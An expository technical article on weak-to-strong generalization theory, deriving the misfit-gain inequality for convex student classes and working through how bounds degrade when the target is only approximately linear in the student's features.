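# Weak-to-strong guarantees when the target concept is only approximately linear in the student's features

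## What does a weak-to-strong guarantee promise, and where does it assume linearity?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable model trained only on a less capable model's labels to become more accurate than that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for the future problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. They finetuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels, then finetuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels for fresh examples. They also finetuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling. Their score, the performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed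 about half the gap. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, students usually closed about a tenth. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* later reported that two human researchers reached a score of 0.23 on a pair of small open models, and that Claude agents then reached 0.97.

Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included. A theorem that guarantees a gain must therefore include a condition that prevents this. In the best-known theorem, some of the supervisor's mistakes are functions that the student cannot express, so it cannot copy them.

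### The setup and its terms

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified version of the experiment. A pretrained network turns each input x into a list of numbers, its features, such as the activations of one layer in a language model. Training keeps the features fixed and adjusts only a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the features, much as practitioners often finetune only a network's last layer. The student class V is the set of all functions that such a readout can produce. "Linear" here always means linear in the features, which can themselves be highly nonlinear functions of the input.

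Write f for the target (the true function), g for the function that the weak supervisor computes, and s for the trained student. Inputs come from a fixed distribution, and ‖h − k‖² stands for the average of (h(x) − k(x))² over it. Four quantities matter:

- the supervisor's error, ‖g − f‖²
- the student's error, ‖s − f‖²
- the misfit, M = ‖s − g‖², which measures how badly the student reproduces the weak labels
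- the gain, G = ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − f‖²

Only the misfit can be computed without correct labels. Training picks the s in V that minimises it. The basic theorem assumes that training has unlimited weakly labelled inputs and finds the exact minimum.

### The theorem

The theorem has two conditions. Realizability means that the target lies in V, so that some readout of the student's features equals f exactly. Convexity means that V contains every weighted average of any two of its members, which is true of linear readouts. Under these conditions Charikar and colleagues prove that

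‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − M, or equivalently G ≥ M.

The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least M, the amount by which the student fails to reproduce the supervisor's labels. The supervisor can be any function, trained in any way. Someone with no correct labels could compute M and know a minimum for the improvement before any test.

The guarantee is relative to the supervisor, so a student can satisfy it and still be poor if the supervisor was worse. When M is zero, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. This agrees with the remark about perfect imitation, since a student class flexible enough to reproduce g will reproduce all of g's mistakes.

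### The proof

The argument treats functions as vectors whose inner product ⟨h, k⟩ is the average of h(x)·k(x). Two functions are at right angles when this average is zero, and ‖h‖² is the squared length of h. Training projects g onto V, so s is the point of V nearest to g.

Take first the case in which V is a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin, as it is for unrestricted linear readouts. The line from s to g must then be at right angles to every direction v inside V. Suppose it were not. Moving the student from s to s + t·v changes the misfit to

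‖g − s‖² − 2t·⟨g − s, v⟩ + t²·‖v‖².

If ⟨g − s, v⟩ were not zero, a small enough t of the same sign would make this less than ‖g − s‖², and s would not be the nearest point. So g − s is at right angles to V.

Now bring in the target. Both s and f lie in V, so the difference s − f is a direction inside V, and g − s is at right angles to it. The points f, s and g form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at s, and Pythagoras gives

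‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖².

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side is the misfit plus the student's error. So for a linear subspace, the gain equals the misfit exactly.

Charikar and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They used a random five-layer network to compute 16 features from 8 inputs, gave the student those features, and drew 100 targets that were linear in them. The weak supervisors had features from a two-layer network. Across the targets, the gain nearly equaled the misfit, as expected when the target is exactly linear and data are plentiful.

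A convex set that is not a subspace needs a little more care, because the student may be pressed against an edge. Walk in a straight line from s towards f:

w(t) = s + t·(f − s), for t between 0 and 1.

By convexity every point of this line is in V. None of them can be nearer to g than s is, so ‖w(t) − g‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖². Expanding the left side and cancelling ‖s − g‖² leaves

2t·⟨f − s, s − g⟩ + t²·‖f − s‖² ≥ 0.

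Divide by t and let t shrink to zero; what remains is ⟨f − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0. Finally, expand the supervisor's error around s:

‖f − g‖² = ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2·⟨f − s, s − g⟩.

The last term is not negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit, which is the theorem. In the picture, the angle at s is now a right angle or wider.

A wider angle makes the gain larger than the misfit. Suppose the single feature x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the student can only learn functions c·x₁ with c between 0 and 1. If the target is 0.5·x₁ and the weak labels are 1.5·x₁, the student learns c = 1, the largest value allowed. The misfit is then 0.25, and the error falls from 1 for the weak labels to 0.25 for the student, a gain of 0.75.

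### A worked example

Let each input have three coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃, independent of one another and each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Products of different coordinates average to zero and squares average to one, so coefficients can simply be squared and added. The student's features are x₁ and x₂. The target is x₁, which lies in the student class, and the weak labels are

g = x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.4·x₃.

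The supervisor's error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. A student with readout a·x₁ + b·x₂ has misfit

(a − 1)² + (b − 0.3)² + 0.16.

The best choice is a = 1 and b = 0.3, so the trained student is x₁ + 0.3·x₂ and the misfit is 0.16. The student's error is 0.3² = 0.09, while its supervisor's is 0.25. The improvement is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which equals the misfit. The triangle has sides 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

The student copied one of the supervisor's two errors in full. It fit the spurious 0.3·x₂ as well as the true x₁, because x₂ is among its features and nothing in the labels distinguishes the two terms. It dropped the other error, 0.4·x₃, because no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ correlates with x₃.

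The same split works for any linear student class. The supervisor's error function g − f is the sum of an in-span part, which is its best approximation within V, and an out-of-span part, which is at right angles to V. When f is in V, the student learns f plus the in-span part. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, call the two parts transmitted and filtered error. They show that for a realizable target, the student's error is the size of the transmitted error, while the misfit and the gain both equal the size of the filtered error.

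A supervisor's accuracy therefore says little about what its student will get. All four supervisors below have error 0.25 on the target x₁:

| Supervisor's mistake | Misfit and gain | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5·x₃ | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.4·x₂ + 0.3·x₃ | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5·x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The guarantee depends on a plain least-squares fit. Li and Cai give a counterexample in which the student's training rule halves its output. When the target and the weak label are both 1, the student outputs 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25 and its supervisor's is zero, so the gain is negative even though the target is realizable. With an incorrect weak label of 2, the same student would output 1, which is correct. Ridge penalties (which hold the weights down) and early stopping, both used in practice, shrink the fit in this way, so a regularised student falls outside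 the theorem even when its features are perfect.

### The step that uses realizability

The proof uses realizability only once, to show that the path from s to f stays inside V. In the subspace proof, this means that s − f is a direction in V, and in the convex proof, that every w(t) belongs to V. The other steps hold for any f. The difference g − s is orthogonal to V because of how the student was trained, and the final expansion around s is an algebraic identity that holds for any three functions.

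If f lies outside V, the line from s to f may leave V at once. Training selects s only over other members of V, so points on that line may be nearer to g than s is. The angle at s can then be acute, and the inequality can fail. In an extreme case, the target is x₁ + 0.5·x₃, the student has only the features x₁ and x₂, and the supervisor is perfect. The student learns x₁. The misfit is 0.25, as large as any in the table, but here it is all error that the student has added, so the gain is −0.25. Charikar and colleagues note that the result depends on f lying in V, writing that under realizability any misfit is only ever "in the correct direction".

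In the theorem, the student is strong only in the sense that the target is an exact linear function of the student's features. The proof does not use the sizes of the two models or the quality of their pretraining.

### The residual

Exact linearity is an idealisation for real networks and concepts, so it is natural to measure how far f is from V. Let f_V be the function in V closest to f, let r = f − f_V be the residual, and let ε = ‖r‖² be its size. Realizability means ε = 0; when ε > 0, the student class is misspecified. ε is the lowest error any readout in V can achieve, and the student would reach it if trained on unlimited correct labels with the same features. Charikar and colleagues use the same quantity in a second theorem, which allows ε > 0 but adds an error term.

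Statisticians have long worked with r. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) split the true average response into its best linear approximation and a remainder that they call the nonlinearity. Least squares alone guarantees that the product of this remainder with each regressor averages to zero. So r is orthogonal to a linear student class and, like the mistakes that the student drops, lies outside the span of the student's features. The limit that keeps the student from copying 0.4·x₃ would also keep it from learning any part of the target outside that span.

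If the target is x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ and the features are x₁ and x₂, the best readout is x₁, because the product x₁·x₂ is uncorrelated with both features. The residual is then 0.1·x₁·x₂, and ε is 0.01. But ε can change for several reasons while the concept stays the same, so 0.01 doesn't measure how nonlinear the concept itself is.

The simplest way to reduce ε is to change the features. Adding the product x₁·x₂ as a third feature brings ε to zero. Finetuning also changes features, and Burns and colleagues saw a similar effect. They trained linear probes, which are linear predictors fitted on a model's fixed internal features, on correct labels. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original features and 78% after the model had first been finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. These accuracies come from finite data, so they don't give a value for ε,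 but they suggest that for most of those tasks ε was above zero in the original features and that weak training reduced it.

Within one network, ε also depends on which layer the features come from. Linear classifiers that separate true from false statements work best on the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In later layers, the information is either lost or no longer linearly separable. Other concepts take a linear form only late in the network. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B on sequences such as days of the week. At layer 5, a small nonlinear network could recover the next item 91% of the time, while a linear readout of the same activations recovered nothing until layer 18 and reached 60% at layer 20. Billa's linear readout was the model's own output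 matrix, and one trained for the task might have succeeded earlier, so the gap probably overstates how nonlinear the early layers are.

The best readout and ε both depend on the input distribution, even when the target and features stay fixed. In the example, suppose x₂ is +1 for 90% of inputs instead of half. Then x₁·x₂ mostly agrees with x₁, the best readout becomes 1.08·x₁, and ε falls to 0.0036. If x₂ is always +1, the target is 1.1·x₁ and the residual is zero. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) illustrates the general point with a curve, whose best linear fit changes with the input distribution, and a straight line, whose best fit is the same for both distributions shown. A small ε on the training inputs is therefore no evidence of a small ε elsewhere, unless it is exactly zero for a reason that also holds there.

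Finally, ε is defined here using squared loss, which determines both which function in V is closest to the target and how the distance between them is measured. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a counterpart of the theorem for Bregman divergences, a wide family of losses that includes the cross-entropy used in classification. They still list realizability as their first condition, but a target that narrowly misses it may do so by different amounts under different losses.

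## How do published bounds allow for a target that is only nearly linear?

The most direct way to allow for a target outside the student class is to keep the inequality for realizable targets and add a correction that shrinks with ε. Charikar and colleagues do this in the second theorem of their paper. Later work drops the assumption about the target but proves a weaker guarantee.

### The theorem with a √ε term

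The second theorem relaxes two conditions at once. The target f may lie outside V, at squared distance ε from f_V, the closest function in the class. The student, now written ŝ, minimises its average squared error on n weakly labelled examples instead of over the whole input distribution. V must still be convex, and the outputs of f, g and every function in V must stay within fixed limits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of examples,

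‖ŝ − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖ŝ − g‖² + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)).

The constant C measures how rich the student class is. The notation O(√ε) means at most some fixed multiple of √ε once ε is small. The value of that multiple, which appears in the proof but not in the theorem, determines whether the theorem guarantees any gain at a particular ε.

Suppose first that data are unlimited, so that the student is s, the exact minimiser. Since f_V lies in V, the basic theorem holds with f_V in place of f:

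‖s − f_V‖² ≤ ‖g − f_V‖² − M.

This step loses nothing, but it compares both models with f_V, and the errors that matter are distances from f. To convert them, Charikar and colleagues use the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two functions is never longer than a detour through a third. For the student, the detour runs through f_V, so ‖s − f‖ ≤ ‖s − f_V‖ + √ε. Squaring both sides gives

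‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖s − f_V‖² + ε + 2√(ε·‖s − f_V‖²).

For the supervisor, the detour from g to f_V runs through f:

‖g − f_V‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² + ε + 2√(ε·‖g − f‖²).

Combining the three inequalities gives

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − M + 2ε + 2√(ε·‖g − f‖²) + 2√(ε·‖s − f_V‖²).

The correction is 2ε, plus 2√(ε × the supervisor's error), plus 2√(ε × the squared distance from the student to the best function in its class). The square-root terms come from squaring a sum of distances. They dominate when ε is small, so halving the correction then requires reducing the residual ε to about a quarter of its size.

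### What the triangle inequalities cost

For the student with features x₁ and x₂, the target x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ has an ε of 0.01, about 1% of the target's mean square. The weak labels are again x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.4·x₃. The supervisor also misses the product term, so its error is 0.26. The student learns x₁ + 0.3·x₂, with a misfit of 0.16 and an error of 0.10. The gain is 0.16, equal to the misfit, as it would be if the target were realizable.

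The formula nevertheless subtracts a large correction:

2 × 0.01 + 2√(0.01 × 0.26) + 2√(0.01 × 0.09) ≈ 0.182.

This exceeds the misfit, so the bound guarantees only that the student's error is at most 0.282, which is higher than the supervisor's 0.26. With the same features and weak labels, the bound guarantees a gain only when ε is below about 0.008.

Part of the bound's looseness comes from converting the student's error against f_V into its error against f. The triangle inequality bounds the student's error by 0.16, but the actual error is 0.10. If the student class is linear, the residual r is orthogonal to it, so Pythagoras gives ‖s − f‖² = ‖s − f_V‖² + ε. The term 2√(ε·‖s − f_V‖²) can then be dropped, which makes the correction in the example 0.122 and the guaranteed gain 0.038.

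A theorem about all convex classes has to keep that term, because f_V may lie on the boundary of V, where r need not be orthogonal to the rest of the class. Suppose the student can learn only c·x₁ with c between 0 and 1, the target is 1.5·x₁, and the weak labels are 0.5·x₁. The best function in the class is x₁, so ε is 0.25. The student learns 0.5·x₁, at squared distance 0.25 from x₁. Its squared error against the target is 1, exactly the triangle inequality's limit of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5. Classes of linear readouts can also have such boundaries, because requiring outputs to stay within fixed limits in effect caps the readout's weights.

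The supervisor's conversion is looser in the example, where the true value of ‖g − f_V‖² is 0.25 and the triangle inequality allows up to 0.372. The two would be equal only if the supervisor's error g − f were a positive multiple of r, meaning that the supervisor overstated the part of the target that the student cannot express. Here the supervisor omits that part, and most of its error is orthogonal to r. The exact effect of ε depends on how the supervisor's error aligns with r, so a formula that uses only their sizes must allow for the worst alignment.

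Corrections can be large on real data too. Charikar and colleagues trained students to predict molecular properties from the features of a model pretrained on molecular data. On the solubility dataset ESOL, the supervisor's error minus the misfit averaged −0.89 for the largest of eight supervisors, so without corrections the theorem would put the student's squared error below zero. The student's actual error averaged 1.39, so the corrections had to add at least 2.28. Some of this may come from limited data instead of ε, and the experiment does not separate the two.

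### The fourth root in the finite-data terms

Finite data add error because the student ŝ, fitted to n examples, differs from the ideal student s. Charikar and colleagues first show that the misfit of ŝ exceeds M by at most an amount of order n^(−1/2). They use a standard uniform-convergence argument, which limits the gap between sample averages and true averages for every function in the class at once.

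They then apply the basic theorem with ŝ itself in the role of the target, which is legitimate because ŝ lies in V:

‖ŝ − s‖² ≤ ‖ŝ − g‖² − M.

The right side is the excess misfit, so the squared distance between the two students is also at most of order n^(−1/2), and the distance ‖ŝ − s‖ is at most of order n^(−1/4). The triangle inequality ‖ŝ − f‖ ≤ ‖s − f‖ + ‖ŝ − s‖ then bounds the error of ŝ. Squaring it produces the product 2·‖s − f‖·‖ŝ − s‖, which is also at most of order n^(−1/4), so halving this term can take sixteen times as many examples.

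More weak labels can make the finite-data terms arbitrarily small, but they don't change ε as long as the student's features stay fixed. The residual also slightly enlarges the finite-data terms, because ‖s − f‖, which is at least √ε, multiplies ‖ŝ − s‖.

### Averaging over supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, assume neither realizability nor convexity. Their result covers a wide family of losses. For squared loss it rests on the same expansion that ends the proof of the basic theorem:

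‖g − f‖² = ‖s − f‖² + M + 2·⟨g − s, s − f⟩.

Xu and colleagues allow the inner product to be negative and bound its size, whereas the basic theorem uses realizability and convexity to keep it nonnegative.

To do so they treat the supervisor as random. A weak model trained on a different sample would give different labels, and usually a different student. Now fix one student s and consider every supervisor that could have produced it, weighted by its probability given s. The average prediction of those supervisors is what they call the posterior mean teacher:

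ḡ(x) = E[g(x) | s],

where E stands for an average over the random training of both models. Once s is fixed, averaging the inner product over supervisors replaces g with ḡ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, then gives

E‖s − f‖² ≤ E‖g − f‖² − E‖s − g‖² + 2√(E‖s − f‖² · E‖s − ḡ‖²).

The last term, the remainder, is zero if the student matches the posterior mean teacher on every input. The average gain then equals the average misfit for any ε.

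Suppose the target is again x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ and the weak labels are x₁ + 0.4·x₃ or x₁ − 0.4·x₃ with equal chance. The student learns x₁ in both cases, so we can't tell from the student which supervisor it had. The posterior mean of the supervisor given the student is therefore x₁, the same as the student. The supervisor's error is 0.17 and the student's is 0.01, so the gain is 0.16, which equals the misfit.

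If the supervisors also have the product term, the weak labels are the target plus or minus 0.4·x₃. The student still learns x₁. The supervisor's error falls to 0.16 and the misfit rises to 0.17, but the gain is only 0.15. The posterior mean teacher ḡ is now the target, at squared distance 0.01 from the student. The remainder is 2√(0.01 × 0.01) = 0.02, which is exactly the difference between misfit and gain. A student in V can match ḡ only if ḡ is also in V. When supervisors are right on average about a target outside V, ḡ equals that target, so no student in V can match it.

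Xu and colleagues also prove that the remainder vanishes in the limit for one family of models. Each supervisor is a linear function of d inputs, with random weights that have a fixed mean and variance B. The student fits a ridge regression on a very large number of random linear features of the same inputs, using n weakly labelled examples. As the dimensions grow and n/d approaches a value q below 1, the misfit tends to B·(1 − q) and the remainder tends to zero. If B = 1 and there are half as many examples as inputs, the average gain tends to 0.5.

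The target can be any fixed function with finite mean square, so ε does not matter here. However, the average supervisor carries no information in this limit, because the mean weights stay bounded in total size while each input coordinate shrinks as d grows, which makes the average prediction tend to zero. The student improves on the supervisor only because it had too few examples to copy all of the supervisor's noise, and a model that always predicted zero would have a lower error than the student.

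Xu and colleagues suggest approximating the posterior mean teacher by averaging the labels of several weak models. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, students trained on these averages had lower test loss than students trained on a single weak model's labels. This agrees with the theory, but averaging also makes the labels less noisy, which could explain the improvement on its own.

### The remainder for one fixed supervisor

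A user usually has one particular supervisor and wants to know about that one. Nothing is then left to average over, so ḡ is g and the inequality becomes

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − M + 2√(‖s − f‖²·M).

Rearranging it gives |‖s − f‖ − √M| ≤ ‖g − f‖. This is the triangle inequality for f, g and s, so it holds for any three functions, whether or not one learned from another. Xu and colleagues prove a version for a student and a supervisor that are statistically independent.

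The inequality guarantees a gain only when the misfit M exceeds the remainder, which happens when the student's error is less than a quarter of M. But the student's error is unknown, and the bound was meant to limit it. For a student in V, that error is at least ε, so the remainder is at least 2√(ε·M). Although the inequality does not assume realizability, it therefore cannot guarantee a gain unless M is greater than 4ε.

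The remainder can also be large when the target is realizable. In the example with target x₁, student error 0.09 and misfit 0.16, the remainder is 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24. The inequality then guarantees no gain, while the basic theorem guarantees a gain of 0.16. When the target includes the product term, the remainder is about 0.253, compared with 0.182 for the correction that Charikar and colleagues derive.

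Xu and colleagues remark that their framework recovers the basic theorem when the student class is convex, because convexity gives the inner product the right sign. To guarantee that sign, the target must also lie in V. In the earlier example with a perfect supervisor, the student class is linear and therefore convex, but 2·⟨g − s, s − f⟩ is −0.5.

### Two-sided bounds for classification

A year earlier, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound for classifiers that also makes no assumption about where the target lies. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q by summing p·log(p/q) over the classes. With the supervisor's probabilities held fixed, minimising it is the same as minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. If M now stands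 for the average KL divergence from the supervisor's probabilities to the student's, then

supervisor's error − C₁√M ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C₁√M.

The upper limit on the student's error is above the supervisor's error, so the student can still be worse than its supervisor. The lower limit caps the improvement, because a student that closely reproduces the weak labels cannot be much better than they are. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on labels from GPT-2-Base, the smallest model in the same family, to predict which of two responses people had judged less harmful. With extra passes over these labels, the student's accuracy fell below its supervisor's 90.95%.

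The bound is also loose. Its constant is C₁ = (√2/γ)·ln(1/γ), where γ is the smallest probability that any of the models gives to any class. If γ is 0.01, C₁ is about 651. No error can then exceed ln(100), or about 4.6, so the bound rules out nothing until the misfit falls below 0.00005. A more direct argument uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence. It reduces the constant to about 71, but the misfit must still be very small for the bound to rule anything out.

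To guarantee a gain, Yao and colleagues again assume that the student class is convex and contains the target. They consider regression models with positive outputs, scaled so that each model's outputs over all inputs form a probability distribution. The student minimises the KL divergence from its own distribution to its supervisor's, often called reverse KL. Under these assumptions, the gain is again at least the misfit.

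Their next theorem drops the realizability assumption, and its bound again includes a √ε term. The KL divergence does not obey a triangle inequality, so each conversion between f_V and f in the proof is an exact equation with a leftover term, such as the integral of (f − f_V)·log(s/f_V). The logarithm is bounded because outputs cannot fall below γ. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the average size of f − f_V by a multiple of √ε, where ε is now a KL divergence. The inequality in the main text omits the √ε term, but the explanation below it and the proof in the appendix include it.

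The finite-data terms in this theorem are of order n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/4) for squared loss, but the proof relies on two students being close whenever their misfits are close, which does not hold in general. Using Pinsker's inequality at that step would give n^(−1/4). Yao and colleagues also prove a version for forward KL, the direction that matches ordinary cross-entropy training. This version has the same √ε term but needs a further condition on the target, student and supervisor, which they say cannot be guaranteed in general.

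Two papers from 2026 study students that learn their own features, and both assume that the target has a convenient form. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), the target is a polynomial of one hidden direction, and the student knows from pretraining a subspace that contains this direction. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the target and the student the same nonlinear formula with different weights, so the target is nonlinear but the student can represent it exactly.

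The table compares the bounds by what each adds to the basic inequality, "student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit".

| Paper | Loss | Assumption on the target | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charikar and colleagues, basic theorem | Squared | Exactly in V | None |
| Charikar and colleagues, second theorem | Squared | Squared distance ε from V | 2ε + 2√(ε·‖g − f‖²) + 2√(ε·‖s − f_V‖²), plus terms of order n^(−1/4) |
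| Xu and colleagues, average over supervisors | Squared (others in the general theorem) | None | 2√(E‖s − f‖² · E‖s − ḡ‖²) |
| Xu and colleagues, one fixed supervisor | Squared | None | 2√(‖s − f‖²·M) |
| Yao and colleagues, two-sided bound | KL, classification | None | Different form: student's error within C₁√M of supervisor's |
| Yao and colleagues, bound without realizability | KL between output distributions | KL divergence ε from V | Order √ε, plus terms stated as order n^(−1/2) |

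## How much of the gain can a small residual remove?

A correction of order √ε has to allow for the worst possible alignment between the supervisor's errors and the residual. For a linear readout fit to unlimited weak labels by ordinary least squares, the gain can instead be calculated exactly. The formula shows that the same small residual can remove almost none of the gain or all of it, depending on the supervisor.

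### The exact gain

Split every function into a part that lies in V and a part at right angles to V. The target is f = f_V + r. The supervisor's error function is g − f = e_in + e_out, where e_in is the in-span part and e_out the out-of-span part. The weak labels are then

g = (f_V + e_in) + (r + e_out).

The first bracket lies in V and the second is orthogonal to V. Least squares keeps the first and drops the second, so the student is s = f_V + e_in, and it differs from the target by e_in − r. These two pieces are at right angles, as are e_in and e_out, so Pythagoras gives both errors:

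- student's error = ‖e_in‖² + ε
- supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

G = ‖e_out‖² − ε.

Li and Cai prove this identity for any closed linear student class. Training rules other than exact least squares generally add a further term. In the student's error, ε replaces the supervisor's out-of-span error. The in-span error cancels because the student copies it in full. The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when the out-of-span error is larger than ε.

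Suppose ε is 0.01, the in-span error is 0.05 and the out-of-span error is 0.04. The supervisor's error is then 0.09 and the student's is 0.06, so the gain is 0.03. With a linear target and the same supervisor errors, the gain would be 0.04, so the residual removes a quarter of it.

Because an out-of-span error cannot be negative, the formula also implies that a student trained in this way is never worse than its supervisor by more than ε. If all of the supervisor's error is out-of-span, the gain is that error minus ε. Li and Cai show that every gain between these limits is possible for a given supervisor error. In one of their examples, ε is 2 and two groups of supervisors both have an average error of 5. The first group's errors average 1 inside the span and 4 outside it, and its students have an average error of 3. The second group's errors average 4 inside and 1 outside, and its students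 have an average error of 6, which is worse than their supervisors. The supervisor's total error is enough to predict whether the student will do better only when that error is below ε, because no student in V can then match it.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar split in high-dimensional linear regression. The student inherits the teacher's error one for one within the subspace it has learned, while training suppresses that error outside the subspace. The student's own fitting error is a separate term that more unlabelled data can shrink to zero, but a term for geometric mismatch remains.

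The performance gap recovered, the score that Burns and colleagues used for accuracy, has a counterpart in squared error. The ceiling is now ε, so the student closes the share

(‖e_out‖² − ε) / (‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖² − ε)

of the gap between its supervisor and that ceiling. In the example this is 0.03 out of 0.08, or 37.5%. With a linear target it would be 0.04 out of 0.09, or about 44%. To close the whole gap the supervisor must have no in-span error, whatever the size of ε.

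### What the misfit reveals

Weak labels alone reveal the misfit, but not the out-of-span error or ε. Write q = g − s for the unexplained part of the weak labels, meaning the part that the student fails to reproduce. From the split above,

q = r + e_out, and M = ‖q‖².

The unexplained part therefore mixes a piece of the truth with the supervisor's mistakes. Replacing e_out by q − r in the formula for the gain gives

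G = ‖q − r‖² − ‖r‖² = M − 2⟨r, q⟩.

Li and Cai write this with f in place of r, which makes no difference because q is orthogonal to f_V. When the target is linear, r is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the basic theorem. Otherwise the misfit is wrong by twice the inner product of the residual with the unexplained labels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that inner product lies between −√(εM) and √(εM), so

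M − 2√(εM) ≤ G ≤ M + 2√(εM).

This interval depends only on the misfit and the size of the residual, and it cannot be narrowed without further information. Given any weak labels with a nonzero misfit, a target with residual r = √(ε/M)·q puts the gain at the lower end, and a target with residual −√(ε/M)·q puts it at the upper end. Both residuals have size exactly ε. If the two targets also share the same best readout f_V, the weak labels, the student, the misfit and the ceiling are the same in both cases.

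The lower end of the interval is above zero only if ε is less than a quarter of the misfit M, so one needs evidence of this to be certain of a gain. The table gives the interval for ε = 0.01.

| Misfit M | M/ε | Lowest possible gain | Highest possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | −0.0075 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.09 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
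| 0.16 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.60 | 4.40 |

As the misfit M grows from zero, the lowest possible gain falls to −ε at M = ε, then rises back to zero at M = 4ε. A very small misfit is fairly harmless because the student is almost a copy of its supervisor and cannot be much better or worse. Beyond 4ε, the guaranteed gain rises slowly as a share of the misfit, which must reach 16ε to guarantee a gain of half the misfit and 400ε to guarantee nine-tenths.

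For a target with mean zero and variance 1, an ε of 0.01 means the best readout explains 99% of the target's variance. Even then, the misfit must exceed 4% of the variance before a gain is certain. If the best readout explains 90%, the threshold is 40%.

The highest possible gain is positive whenever the misfit is positive. Knowing M and ε can therefore be enough to show that the student is better than its supervisor, but never that it is worse. Showing that the student is worse also requires some knowledge of the form of the nonlinear part.

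Li and Cai's more general sensitivity interval allows for such knowledge. Suppose that someone has a rough guess f₀ at the target, and is willing to assume that the part of f − f₀ outside the student's span has a root mean square of at most ρ. Then

G lies within M − 2⟨f₀, q⟩ ± 2ρ√M,

and again no narrower interval is valid on these assumptions alone. Setting f₀ = 0 and ρ = √ε recovers M ± 2√(εM).

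For example, let the student's features be x₁ and x₂, the target x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂, and the weak labels x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂. The misfit is 0.01, and knowing only that ε is 0.01, we can place the gain anywhere from −0.01 to 0.03. If we guess that the target's nonlinear part is 0.08·x₁·x₂ and assume that the guess is off by at most ρ = 0.02, the range shrinks to between −0.010 and −0.002. The whole range is negative, so the student must do worse than its supervisor. The true gain is −0.01. This conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed ρ. Li and Cai note that disagreement among supervisors cannot be used to determine ρ, since all of them may share the same mistake.

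### The same lower limit for convex classes

Like the theorem of Charikar and colleagues for nearly linear targets, the lower end of the interval holds for convex student classes in general, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let V be closed and convex, let s be its nearest member to g, and let f_V be its nearest member to f. Expanding the supervisor's error around s, as in the proof of the basic theorem, gives

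G = M + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩.

Since f = f_V + r, this is

G = M + 2⟨g − s, s − f_V⟩ − 2⟨g − s, r⟩.

Since f_V lies in V, the argument of the basic proof, with f_V in place of the target, shows that ⟨g − s, s − f_V⟩ is not negative. Cauchy–Schwarz limits the last term to 2√(εM). Therefore

G ≥ M − 2√(εM).

The 4ε rule thus holds for any closed convex class. The upper limit on the gain does not hold for every such class, because the middle term can be large. In the earlier example of a student held at its largest allowed weight, ε was zero and the misfit was 0.25, but the gain was 0.75.

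This bound is tighter than the triangle-inequality bound because it treats the two errors together. Moving the target from f_V to f changes the supervisor's squared error by ε − 2⟨g − f_V, r⟩ and the student's by ε − 2⟨s − f_V, r⟩. Bounding each change separately assumes the worst case for both. Subtracting the student's change from the supervisor's cancels the ε terms and everything the student and supervisor have in common, leaving only −2⟨g − s, r⟩.

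The new correction is in fact never larger than the old one. Since s is the nearest member of V to g, the distance √M is at most the distance from g to f_V, which is at most ‖g − f‖ + √ε. Multiplying by 2√ε gives

2√(εM) ≤ 2ε + 2√(ε·‖g − f‖²).

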